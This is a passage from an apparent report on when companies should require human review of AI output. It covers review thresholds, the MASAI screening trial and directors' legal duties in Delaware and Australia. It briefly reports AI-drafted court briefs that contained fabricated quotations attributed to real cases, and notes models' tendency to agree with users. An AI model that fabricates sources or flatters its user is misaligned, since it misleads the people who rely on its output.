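Suppose Corrin makes 1,000 AI-assisted purchases a year. An error costs $100,000 on any of the 50 large purchases and $2,000 on any of the 950 small ones. As before, 4% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch half the errors and there are no false overrides. The AI system marks 100 purchases as uncertain, five of them large, and those 100 contain 40% of the errors. The chance of error is therefore 16% for the uncertain purchases and about 2.7% for the others. Reviewers have time to check only 20 purchases.

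| How Corrin picks 20 purchases | Average loss prevented | Gain after $12,000 of review costs |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | $2,760 | −$9,240 |
| At random from the 100 uncertain ones | $11,040 | −$960 |
| At random from the 50 large ones | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| The five large uncertain ones, then 15 other large ones | $60,000 | $48,000 |

In this example, stakes are a better guide than confidence for choosing which purchases to review, because losses vary by a factor of 50 and the chance of error by a factor of only six. If all the purchases were of similar size, confidence would be the better guide. With more reviewers, Corrin should check all 50 large purchases but none of the small ones, since a $600 review of even an uncertain small purchase would prevent an average loss of only $160.

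If reviews take different amounts of time, Corrin should rank them by their net gain per hour. A five-hour review that gains $600 is a better use of time than a 15-hour review that gains $900.

A low threshold can also reduce the catch rate. Suppose 20 decisions a week pass the threshold and reviewers have 40 hours. They could spend five hours on each of the eight largest, which average $200,000 in stakes, and catch half the errors. That would prevent an average of $32,000 in losses a week. Or they could spend two hours on each of the 20. If the other 12 average $50,000 and the catch rate falls to 20%, they would prevent only $17,600. Reviewing all 20 is better only if the catch rate stays above about 36%. Corrin could test this by planting errors in busy and quiet weeks and comparing the catch rates.

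### What happens when AI output outgrows its reviewers

Software companies have the most experience with this problem because they already review most code before using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for review before it is added to the main product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

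By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing code had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewer checked 84%, up from about 19%.

As human review became less common, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These figures suggest that the company's capacity for detailed review hardly grew, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

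Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The human reviews may have been catching few serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them adequately. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that the growing volume of changes could hide a rise in reversals. The company could also undo a bad change, which Corrin can't do with an acquisition.

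The researchers also measured delay, which counts toward c. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar ones by the same developer. The researchers recommend that companies plan review capacity and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, which would amount to setting a threshold.

Frequent requests for approval can cause a similar problem. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to tianpan.co (2026), an earlier study by researchers at Berkeley and Google found that people clicked through 70.2% of one type of security warning in Chrome.

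Most of the requests may have been harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless. The better test is whether the 7% of requests that users refused included the dangerous ones.

Still, a low threshold makes reviewers more likely to become inattentive because they seldom find anything wrong. Confident AI output adds to this risk. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Reviewers would therefore look least closely at confident output, even when it is wrong.

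### A test in breast cancer screening

The best test of allocating review by risk comes from medicine. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI support. The AI system gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. Images that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

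In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 338 compared with 262, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

To see which cancers screening had missed, the researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could easily be chance. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval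 cancers to 18% more. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse.

In these results, the catch rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant improvement. About 1.5% of healthy women in each group received a false alarm, the equivalent of a false override. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so false alarms outnumbered the cancers found by more than two to one. If a false alarm were as harmful as a missed cancer, the formula would imply that nobody should be screened. Screening is worthwhile because a false alarm usually means further tests and some anxious days, whereas a missed cancer can be fatal. Corrin needs to compare the harm of a false override with the harm of a missed error before it decides how many false overrides it can tolerate.

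The saving can be smaller or larger than 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports savings from about 38% to 63% in different studies, depending on where the operator sets the threshold for a second reader. A company that routes its AI output by risk would also have to choose where to set its threshold for review.

MASAI supports giving riskier cases more review, but it did not test a stakes threshold. The trial varied review by the chance of cancer, not by the harm from missing it, which is serious for any woman. It also provides no evidence for skipping review, because at least one radiologist read every woman's images. Because the AI both assigned the readers and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the higher detection rate.

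Radiologists also have advantages Corrin's reviewers lack. They specialize in one task and read thousands of similar images, and within about two years they can learn which cancers they missed. The AI was scoring images it had not produced, whereas a company may have to rely on a model's confidence in its own memo. Corrin could run a similar trial on its supplier contracts, with one reviewer for most and two for the riskiest, but it would never make enough acquisitions to run one on those.

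## What the law expects of directors and officers who rely on AI

A review that is worth its cost to Corrin may also matter to its directors and officers because shareholders can sue them over a bad decision. Suppose Corrin is incorporated in Delaware, like most of America's largest companies, and buys its competitor for $200m based on the AI-drafted memo. The sales forecast proves wrong and Corrin loses $50m. The directors' liability depends more on how they reached their decision than on the forecast.

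### The duty to be informed

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which includes gathering the important information reasonably available before they decide. If they do that, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the outcome, a court applying Delaware's business judgment rule won't replace their decision with its own, even if the decision was disastrous. Shareholders who claim that directors were careless must prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

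The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, failed that test in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, but had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. The price was about 45% above market, but it came from estimates of how much debt a buyer could repay, not of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent, partly because they had not found out how Van Gorkom arrived at the price.

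Corrin's board could make the same mistake with a forecast from an AI model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) argues that directors who rely on AI to become reasonably informed must also be reasonably informed about the AI itself. They should know that AI produced the forecast, which documents it used and who checked the result, but they probably don't need to know how a language model works.

Careless directors rarely pay damages. After the Trans Union case, Delaware let companies waive directors' liability for carelessness, but not for bad faith, and most large companies have adopted the waiver. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend the waiver to senior officers, except in lawsuits brought on the company's own behalf.

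### The duty of oversight

Directors also have duties between decisions. Under the *Caremark* ruling of 1996 and later cases, they must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and must not ignore those reports. Shareholders have to show that the directors made no real attempt to set up such a system or consciously failed to monitor it. Either failure is hard to prove, but both count as bad faith, so the waiver doesn't protect the directors.

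*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products were contaminated with listeria and killed three people. According to the shareholders, managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed government food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this did not show the directors had tried to oversee safety, and let the case proceed.

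An AI tool could create a similar gap even at a company with a reporting procedure. Corrin's complaint-sorting tool misfiled three reports of leaking acid, so managers never saw them and could not have told the board. As Goodwin notes, tools that select and frame what directors see become part of the company's reporting system. Directors who set up that reporting system in good faith would probably not be liable for the misfiled complaints. Their position would be much weaker if an employee had warned them about the tool and they had kept using it.

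Officers owe a duty of oversight too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the company's former head of human resources could be liable for ignoring signs of sexual harassment, though it later dismissed the case on other grounds. An officer's duty normally covers the part of the business she runs. Corrin's head of customer service would therefore have to act on signs that the refund agent was misapplying the returns policy, or report them to someone who could.

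### Whether software counts as an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on any other person if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the company chose the person with reasonable care. An investment bank's valuation is a typical example.

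A chatbot is not an officer or employee, and the provision on outside experts refers to a "person". A director who asks ChatGPT what a competitor is worth and acts on the answer is therefore unlikely to have this protection. AI output arguably becomes a company record once someone saves it, but that reading would let directors protect themselves by saving a file. Even without the protection, directors would be liable only if shareholders proved a breach of duty.

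Corrin's directors are better protected if the finance director checks the forecast and presents it as her own opinion, because the information then comes from an officer. Forwarding the memo may not be enough. Trans Union's directors claimed that section 141(e) protected their reliance on Van Gorkom's talk, but the court disagreed because he barely knew what was in the merger agreement he was describing. A finance director who presents an AI memo without checking it could be just as poorly informed.

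A proper review can therefore give directors legal protection that the raw AI output can't. But Section 141(e) covers only board members, so it does not protect the finance director herself.

### The chief executive who consulted ChatGPT

A chief executive's use of AI came before the Court of Chancery in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026). Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500m plus an earn-out, under which it would owe the sellers $3.12 for each dollar of later revenue above $69.8m, up to $250m. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specified causes, such as intentional dishonesty.

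In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff forecast that releasing the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, in August would trigger an earn-out of about $192m. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, already thought he had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that dismissing the three with cause would probably not cancel the earn-out and could provoke a lawsuit.

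Kim consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earn-out would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earn-out or take over the studio. ChatGPT then drafted a strategy in case the negotiations failed, and Krafton followed most of it over the next month. The company posted a message to the game's fans, prepared its legal defence and locked the studio out of the online platform it needed to publish the game. On 1 July Krafton dismissed Gill and the founders, claiming that they intended to release the game too early.

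During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped that explanation and argued instead that the founders had secretly given up most of their work and that all three had downloaded huge numbers of company files. Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles, and that the three had taken the files to protect the studio, not to deceive anyone. On 16 March 2026 she ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She restored Gill as chief executive and extended the earn-out period by 258 days. She left any damages for a second phase of the case.

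Krafton was liable for breach of contract, not for using ChatGPT, so the court did not decide whether Kim had breached a duty to his own company by relying on a chatbot. The dismissals would have breached the contract even if a consultant had planned them. ChatGPT's strategy and Kim's messages to colleagues helped show that Krafton wanted to avoid the earn-out and that its stated reasons were pretexts. Kim also admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs.

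Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's conversations with AI may not be privileged (protected from disclosure as legal advice) unless they involve advice from a lawyer. The other side in a lawsuit may obtain conversations that aren't privileged.

A rule requiring review of the AI output might not have saved Krafton. Park had already warned Kim about the main danger, and ChatGPT's first answer was consistent with her warning. Krafton lacked someone with the authority to stop its chief executive.

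### Australia's courts and the overloaded director

Australian directors also owe a duty of care and diligence, and courts have been strict about requiring them to read what they approve. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the shopping-centre owner Centro had approved accounts that described about A$1.5bn of short-term debt as long-term. The Federal Court held that they should have read the accounts closely enough to notice the error. The judge said that a board can and must control the information it receives, so directors can't use its volume as an excuse (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, *The role of AI in corporate governance*, 2026).

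Justice Lee relied on those remarks in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), in which Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, accused 11 former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment of failing to deal properly with money-laundering risks. The board's papers ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. The court cleared the seven non-executive directors, who did not work in the business day to day, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. It found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. It later fined Bekier A$700,000 and barred him from managing companies for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and barred her for seven years, as Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026)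 reports.

Lee suggested that directors could use AI to cope with long board papers, if they did so openly and under a formal policy. But Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* reports that Lee did not consider AI summaries a substitute for careful reading. These comments don't bind later courts, because the case was about money laundering and its outcome did not depend on anyone's use of AI. Lawyers will probably still quote them, because they are the first from an Australian court on AI in the boardroom.

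The rest of the judgment may matter more to companies that use AI. The non-executive directors could rely on managers to tell them about risks unless they had reason to doubt those managers. Bekier could not use that defence, because he knew the risks were higher than the board papers suggested. By the same reasoning, a finance director who knew that nobody had checked the acquisition forecast would probably have to tell the board.

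Australia's counterpart to section 141(e) protects directors' reliance on employees and experts only if the directors assess the advice independently. The law firm Lander & Rogers points out that this may be extremely difficult if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer. The firm also asks whether a board that delegates work to an employee must now consider how competently that employee uses AI.

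*Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use* (Hinks, 2026) reports that two Italian professors want directors to be legally accountable if they can't show that they understood and documented AI's role in a decision. South Africa's King V code of 2025 takes a softer approach. It makes boards responsible for governing technology, including AI, but departing from it does not in itself break the law because it is a code of good practice.

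### How directors use AI themselves

The evidence on how many directors use AI for board work is mixed. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 92% of directors had used AI for this work in the previous six months, and 60% of those directors sat on boards with no formal AI policy. But in Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 71% of respondents at public companies didn't know whether their boards had used AI to prepare for or run meetings. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), describes directors' use as limited and often informal.

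Who was surveyed may explain much of the difference. Deloitte mainly surveyed company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff, who may not know what directors do on their own laptops. OnBoard sells software to boards, so its respondents may be keener on technology than most. The company also benefits if boards think they are falling behind.

Few boards seem to have rules for checking AI output. In Deloitte's survey, 51% of public companies had no AI policy or guidance specifically for the board. Only 8% (about six of the 72 that answered) expected directors to have AI output reviewed by a person or checked for accuracy.

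Many more boards have discussed the subject. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) reports a survey of 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, another seller of board software. In it, 84% said their boards had discussed which decisions should stay human-led. This is weak evidence of action, since 98% said their boards had discussed quantum computing. *Bots in the boardroom*, a *Fortune* article (Birchall, 2026), reports a stricter measure from Board Intelligence: 49% of directors said their boards were actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Neither figure shows how many boards have set a threshold.

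Birchall also reports that Lloyds Banking Group has an AI agent that helps directors plan agendas and analyze material before meetings. At another company, which makes frequent acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. That is a sensible precaution against a model's tendency to agree with its user, though a fluent case against a good deal could also mislead the board. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law.

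When managers and directors both use AI, the same document may be summarized twice. Corrin's finance team could use one model to draft a 20-page acquisition memo, and a director could ask another to cut it to a page. If the second model leaves out the largest customer's right to cancel, the director may never learn of it, even if the finance team checked every line. Sharry and colleagues recommend that managers disclose how they used AI to prepare board papers and that directors disclose how they used it to read them.

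### Whether a written threshold protects directors

No court appears to have decided whether a written review threshold protects directors, so any answer must rest on the general rules. A threshold should help most with the duty of oversight. If Corrin's rule names the reviewers and requires managers to report missed reviews to the board, the rule is good evidence that the directors tried to set up a working system.

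Setting a review threshold could also help directors in Australia, where the business judgment rule covers only conscious decisions. Bekier could not use the rule to defend his handling of a gambling business linked to organized crime, because he had no evidence that he had decided anything about it. According to Ashurst, a deliberate choice not to act may qualify. Directors make such a choice when they compare the costs and decide not to require review below $250,000, but not if they have never considered the subject.

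In Delaware, a review threshold adds little to directors' protection against damages for carelessness, because most already have a waiver. Officers may gain more, because their waiver has a large gap and section 141(e) doesn't cover them.

A threshold doesn't help with risks it leaves out. Corrin's $250,000 rule, for example, would miss the cheaper seal that might leak acid. A court would probably regard safety as critical to a company whose pumps carry acid, just as food safety was critical to Blue Bell. If someone were injured, the threshold might count against the directors, since it would show they had thought about the company's money but not its customers' safety.

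Having the rule also doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Ashurst expects courts to examine records made at the time for the questions directors asked. Lee cleared Star's non-executive directors but criticized them because their minutes did not show them pressing managers on obvious risks. If the AI memo's sales forecast was well above the finance director's, a page explaining why the board accepted the higher figure would be better evidence of care than a copy of the review policy.

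### When directors break their own rule

Breaking an internal rule is not automatically a breach of duty. The Krafton case is a loose parallel, since it concerned a contract. Will thought the mass downloads were wrong, but held that violating a company's IT policy was not the "intentional act of dishonesty" the contract required. Directors' duties also have their own tests, and missing one review because of a clerical error is unlikely to amount to gross negligence.

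The greater danger is that a written rule makes it easier to prove what directors knew. Suppose Corrin's board skips the required review of the acquisition memo to beat a rival bidder. The rule would make it hard for the directors to claim they hadn't realized the memo needed checking. Shareholders could argue that the directors consciously disregarded a known risk, which a waiver of liability for carelessness would not cover.

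The directors would have a much better defence if they had recorded a reason for the exception. If the minutes showed, for example, that the offer expired in 24 hours and that an accountant had checked the competitor's three largest contracts instead, the exception would look like a business judgement. If managers skip 30 of 100 required reviews and the board reads about it every quarter but does nothing, the board's inaction looks more like ignoring a warning.

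A company also takes on legal risk when it promises outsiders that a person will make or check decisions. Patients could pursue contract claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth because the insurers had promised in their documents that doctors or clinical staff would make certain decisions. If Corrin promises in its contracts that a person will check every AI decision about a refund, customers may be able to sue when nobody does, even if no director has breached a duty to Corrin.

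Fear of lawsuits could lead a board to set its threshold too high, or to require review only of "important" output so that nobody can prove a breach. A vague rule like that is harder for staff to follow. Directors would probably be safer with a specific threshold that reviewers have time to apply and a written procedure for exceptions.

### When avoiding AI might be careless

Directors might one day face criticism for using too little AI. Australia's business judgment rule requires them to inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe is appropriate. According to the governance site Better Boards, Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, has noted a suggestion that the rule could sometimes require directors to use AI. The argument is that as AI makes more information available, the amount a director should reasonably gather may rise too.

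A company can be negligent for failing to use available technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner partly responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The comparison is weaker for a board because a radio was cheap and obviously useful, while AI's value varies from task to task. Delaware's gross negligence standard is also far more lenient than the ordinary negligence standard applied to the tugs. The law firm Fenwick, in *AI in the Boardroom*, expects the business judgment rule to protect most decisions about AI strategy, and treats failure to adopt AI as a possible missed opportunity. A board that ignores AI's risks while the company depends on it is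 more likely to raise a question of oversight.

The argument is most persuasive for narrow tasks that AI has been shown to do well. Suppose the competitor has 3,000 contracts and Corrin's lawyers have time to read 200. Software that reliably finds cancellation clauses could search the other 2,800 contracts and send the lawyers any with clauses that looked dangerous. If Corrin had tested the software and found that it worked, its directors might struggle to explain why they had left those contracts unread.

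## Should the line be set at the top? The argument and its objections

The law leaves Corrin's directors largely free to choose a review rule, so they need some other reason to prefer a fixed one. Lewis Liu, in *AI governance for boards*, tells directors to "mandate human sign-off on anything material". Rohan Sharma (2026), in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, wants boards to create pause points where a person must authorize high-stakes actions. Neither gives an amount, and a hurried manager can sign off without checking anything. The case for a stricter rule, set by a company's leaders and requiring a real review, has five premises:

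1. Some errors would cost the company more than it can absorb or undo.
2. People who use AI output can't reliably tell when it is wrong.
3. Review catches enough errors to be worth its cost.
4. A rule written in advance can recognize high-stakes decisions.
5. Leaders are better placed than users to write that rule.

A company that accepts all but the last premise should still have a threshold, but could let its business units set it. If it also doubts that a rule can recognize high stakes, it should let its staff decide what to review.

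### Large losses and the cost of delay

Corrin could survive a bad seal contract, but a $50m loss on the acquisition might force it to sell itself. Large losses can also build up from small actions. Sharma describes a purchasing agent that negotiates ever lower prices, as instructed, until a critical supplier collapses, which the company can't undo by offering to pay more.

Caution can also harm a company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (2026) advises boards to consider "the risk of not moving boldly enough". Capital Brief's *APRA warns banks, super funds and insurers have fallen behind on AI* reports that even APRA, which supervises Australia's banks and insurers, accepts that slow adoption of AI could put a firm at a strategic disadvantage.

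Delay could cancel the benefit of reviewing Corrin's acquisition memo. The review would prevent an average loss of about $1m. If the deal is worth $20m to Corrin on average, and a week's delay adds five percentage points to the chance of losing it to a rival, the delay also costs $1m on average. But Corrin can avoid most of the delay by having reviewers check the contract summaries while the finance team is still drafting. A high threshold also limits delay to a few decisions a year, so the objection is stronger against a low threshold than against having any threshold.

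### Whether users can spot the errors

Most of the people who failed to spot wrong answers in experiments were members of the public solving puzzles or answering trivia questions. A purchasing manager with 20 years' experience could fairly object that Corrin can learn little about her from those results.

Corrin could test her by giving her 40 supplier comparisons, ten of them wrong, and asking which ones she would send for checking. Choosing 12 at random would catch three of the errors on average. If she chose 12 and caught nine, the second premise would be false for her, and compulsory review of her work would add little.

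The premise is more likely to hold for the acquisition, because the memo covers contract law, accounting and the demand for pumps, and few readers know all three well. But Corrin can't run the same test on acquisition memos, because it doesn't have 40 with known answers.

### Reviewers who know less than the AI

A weak reviewer can make decisions worse. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone would be right 80% of the time, accuracy falls to 80% when she replaces every answer she disagrees with. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when AI models graded the answers of more accurate models. They recommend measuring each reviewing model's errors against known answers, separately for each model it grades.

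But a reviewer doesn't have to be better than the AI at the whole task. She may be unable to forecast the competitor's sales but still able to check the memo's description of a customer's contract against the contract itself. It also helps if she can stop a decision and demand evidence but can't substitute her own answer. A mistaken objection then delays the decision but doesn't replace a good recommendation with a bad one.

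*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends showing the final decision-maker which factors no person has evaluated, and letting them order a full review. At Corrin, the board could see that someone had checked the customer contracts but nobody had checked the growth rate. As models improve, reviewers will be able to help with fewer tasks, so a company can't assume the third premise will stay true.

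### Rules that go out of date

Split orders, contract summaries that omit liabilities and forecasts that staff reuse for bigger decisions already cast doubt on the fourth premise. GRC Report adds that the board can't decide alone which choices people will accept from a machine. Employees, investors and regulators may each draw the line elsewhere and move it after a scandal. Listed types of decision and novelty triggers reduce these problems but don't remove them.

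The law firm HFW thinks detailed rules are a poor fit for technology that changes as quickly as AI. Its *AI in financial services* recommends applying existing principles to new problems instead of writing an ever-growing set of rules. That advice concerns government regulation, though, and a board can change its own rule at the next meeting.

A stakes threshold also stays useful longer than a rule about particular AI systems. Overpaying for the competitor would cost Corrin $50m whichever model wrote the memo. But the AI's error rate and the share of errors reviewers notice will change between models, and both affect where the threshold should be, which is a reason to retest it regularly.

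### Whether leaders know enough

Many directors admit they are poorly equipped for this. AB magazine's *AI buck stops with boards* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of non-executive directors called their boards' practices inadequate to oversee AI. In an April 2026 letter, APRA observed that many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge managers on AI, and that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations.

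Some choices that look technical are partly business decisions. TianPan.co's *Board-Level AI Governance* (2026), a blog post, points out that engineers choose settings such as a fraud detector's confidence threshold within an unstated upper limit on risk. Setting that limit is a business decision. Tom Petro (2025), in *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, makes a similar argument about the accuracy of medical AI. If Corrin's refund agent pays only claims that are very likely to be valid, it will turn away honest customers, but if it pays more freely, it will pay some dishonest ones. An engineer can measure this trade-off but has no special authority to decide how Corrin should make it. A board that never asks about the engineer's choice has still accepted it. Board Agenda's *How to avoid an AI failure* (2026) argues the same about boards that approve AI systems without questioning their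 assumptions.

So directors' lack of expertise is a good reason not to have them estimate error rates, but a weaker reason not to have them decide how much Corrin can afford to lose.

People who want to use a tool also have a reason to classify it leniently. SR 11-7, the old American guidance, called for banks to validate models before using them. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks skipped this step for Microsoft Copilot and similar tools by calling them productivity tools instead of models, and most of the industry still thinks this was right. But senior managers presumably went along with it, so the example doesn't show that leaders would have been stricter. Krafton's chief executive wanted to escape the earn-out, and so was a poor judge of whether ChatGPT's plan needed checking. Leaders are better placed than users to decide what needs review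 only if they don't have the same reason to be lenient.

### The case for ignoring who or what did the work

A more basic objection is that review should depend on the decision, not on whether anyone used AI. If a $200m purchase needs a careful check when AI writes the memo, it also needs one when an analyst does.

British financial regulators take roughly this view. The law firm Freshfields describes the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) as "technology-agnostic", meaning they neither require nor forbid particular technologies. According to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services?*, Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, said the existing rules on managers' personal responsibility gave the FCA "enough regulatory bite" without new rules for AI. Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body, agrees in CII's *PFS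 welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services* that good governance can deal with the risks.

Parliament's Treasury Committee disagreed. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that the committee called the regulators' approach "wait-and-see" and warned of potentially serious harm to consumers and the financial system. Both sides are arguing about what regulators should write. A company can't settle its own policy by siding with the FCA, because a regulator that judges firms by their results leaves each firm to work out how its AI might fail.

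American courts have come closer to testing the objection. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI in a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text. Many of the 13 public comments said that lawyers already had to file accurate documents. The court dropped the idea and warned lawyers in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

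In February 2026 the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The judges found that she had used AI to write much or all of it, had not verified it and had then been evasive. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) cited a database of 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed invented material, and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". She noted that the errors are getting harder to spot, because AI now tends to attribute false quotations to real cases instead of inventing whole cases.

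This counts against the technology-neutral view but doesn't refute it. More lawyers use AI than before, so errors could rise even if each lawyer became more careful. Comparing courts that require a certificate with courts that don't would provide better evidence. The certificate might not have stopped this lawyer either, since she was evasive when judges questioned her directly, but it would have made her consider the question before she filed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, doubts that the general federal rule on court papers deters such errors and proposes amending it for generative AI.

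According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), APRA found a similar weakness in companies, which tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and so missed features such as behaviour that changes after deployment. Staff can't work out what to look for from a general duty to be careful.

### Two identical memos

Suppose Corrin's board receives two identical memos recommending the $200m purchase. An analyst spent three months on one, and a model wrote the other overnight. If both overstate the competitor's sales, Corrin would lose the same amount by acting on either, so reviewing only the model's memo looks like prejudice.

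But the directors don't know whether the forecast is right, so they have to judge it partly by where it came from. If 4% of the analyst's past forecasts were badly wrong and 12% of the model's were, the same forecast deserves less trust when it comes from the model. If the figures were reversed, Corrin should review the analyst's memo first. A good record of past errors supports the technology-neutral view, because it lets the company compare people and software on the same scale. For acquisitions, Corrin has no such record for the model and probably only a limited one for the analyst.

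The model's speed removes some checks that nobody planned. In three months the analyst would probably show drafts to colleagues, telephone a few customers and change her mind about something. None of that happens when the model produces the same text overnight.

An executive can run a model many times and show the board only the answer he likes. Suppose the model's sales forecasts follow a bell curve from run to run, with an average of $100m and a standard deviation of $10m. The highest of 20 forecasts will be about $119m on average. An executive who wants the deal could produce 20 memos in an afternoon and send the board the most optimistic, and the directors would have no way of knowing about the other 19. He could also pressure an analyst, but hiring 20 analysts to choose from would take months, and somebody would reveal what he was doing.

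A model may also make the same mistakes as the models other companies use. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell in proportion. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes these figures less certain.

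*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula is

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten different models, with a correlation of about 0.40, were equivalent to about 2.2. By the same formula, the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* are equivalent to about 1.2.

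If a rival offers $195m for the competitor, Corrin's directors might take that as a sign that $200m is reasonable, but the sign is much weaker if the rival's forecast came from a similar model. The harm can also extend beyond the bidders. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring system can look best to each firm that uses it and still leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgements would.

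Human analysts also share errors, because they read the same industry reports and can all miss the same recession. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how we expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the researcher chooses. So human analysts and AI models probably differ only in how much they share errors.

The last difference is that the analyst can answer for her work. She can say which figures she doubts and what she left out, and she may lose her job if she misled the board. A model will answer the same questions, but its answer is new text that may not describe how it produced the forecast. American Banker asks whether a bank could name the individual, and not just the committee, accountable for each AI agent in its critical work. Corrin could name its finance director as the memo's owner, but she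 would have to check the memo's main figures before she could defend them, and that checking is much of the review.

Corrin could therefore write a rule that doesn't mention AI. For any decision above the threshold, a named person must have traced the memo's main claims to the evidence and be ready to answer questions about them. An analyst's memo usually meets that standard when it arrives, but a model's doesn't until somebody has worked through it. The rule would also catch an analyst who hadn't checked the evidence, and staff couldn't escape it by hiding their use of AI. That will matter more as office software adds AI features and fewer documents are purely human work.

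The technology-neutral objection is right about what should trigger a review but less convincing about what reviewers should ask. Some questions would still have to be specific to AI, such as which model wrote the memo, how many versions it produced and whether the vendor has updated the model since the last test.

### Four ways to divide the work

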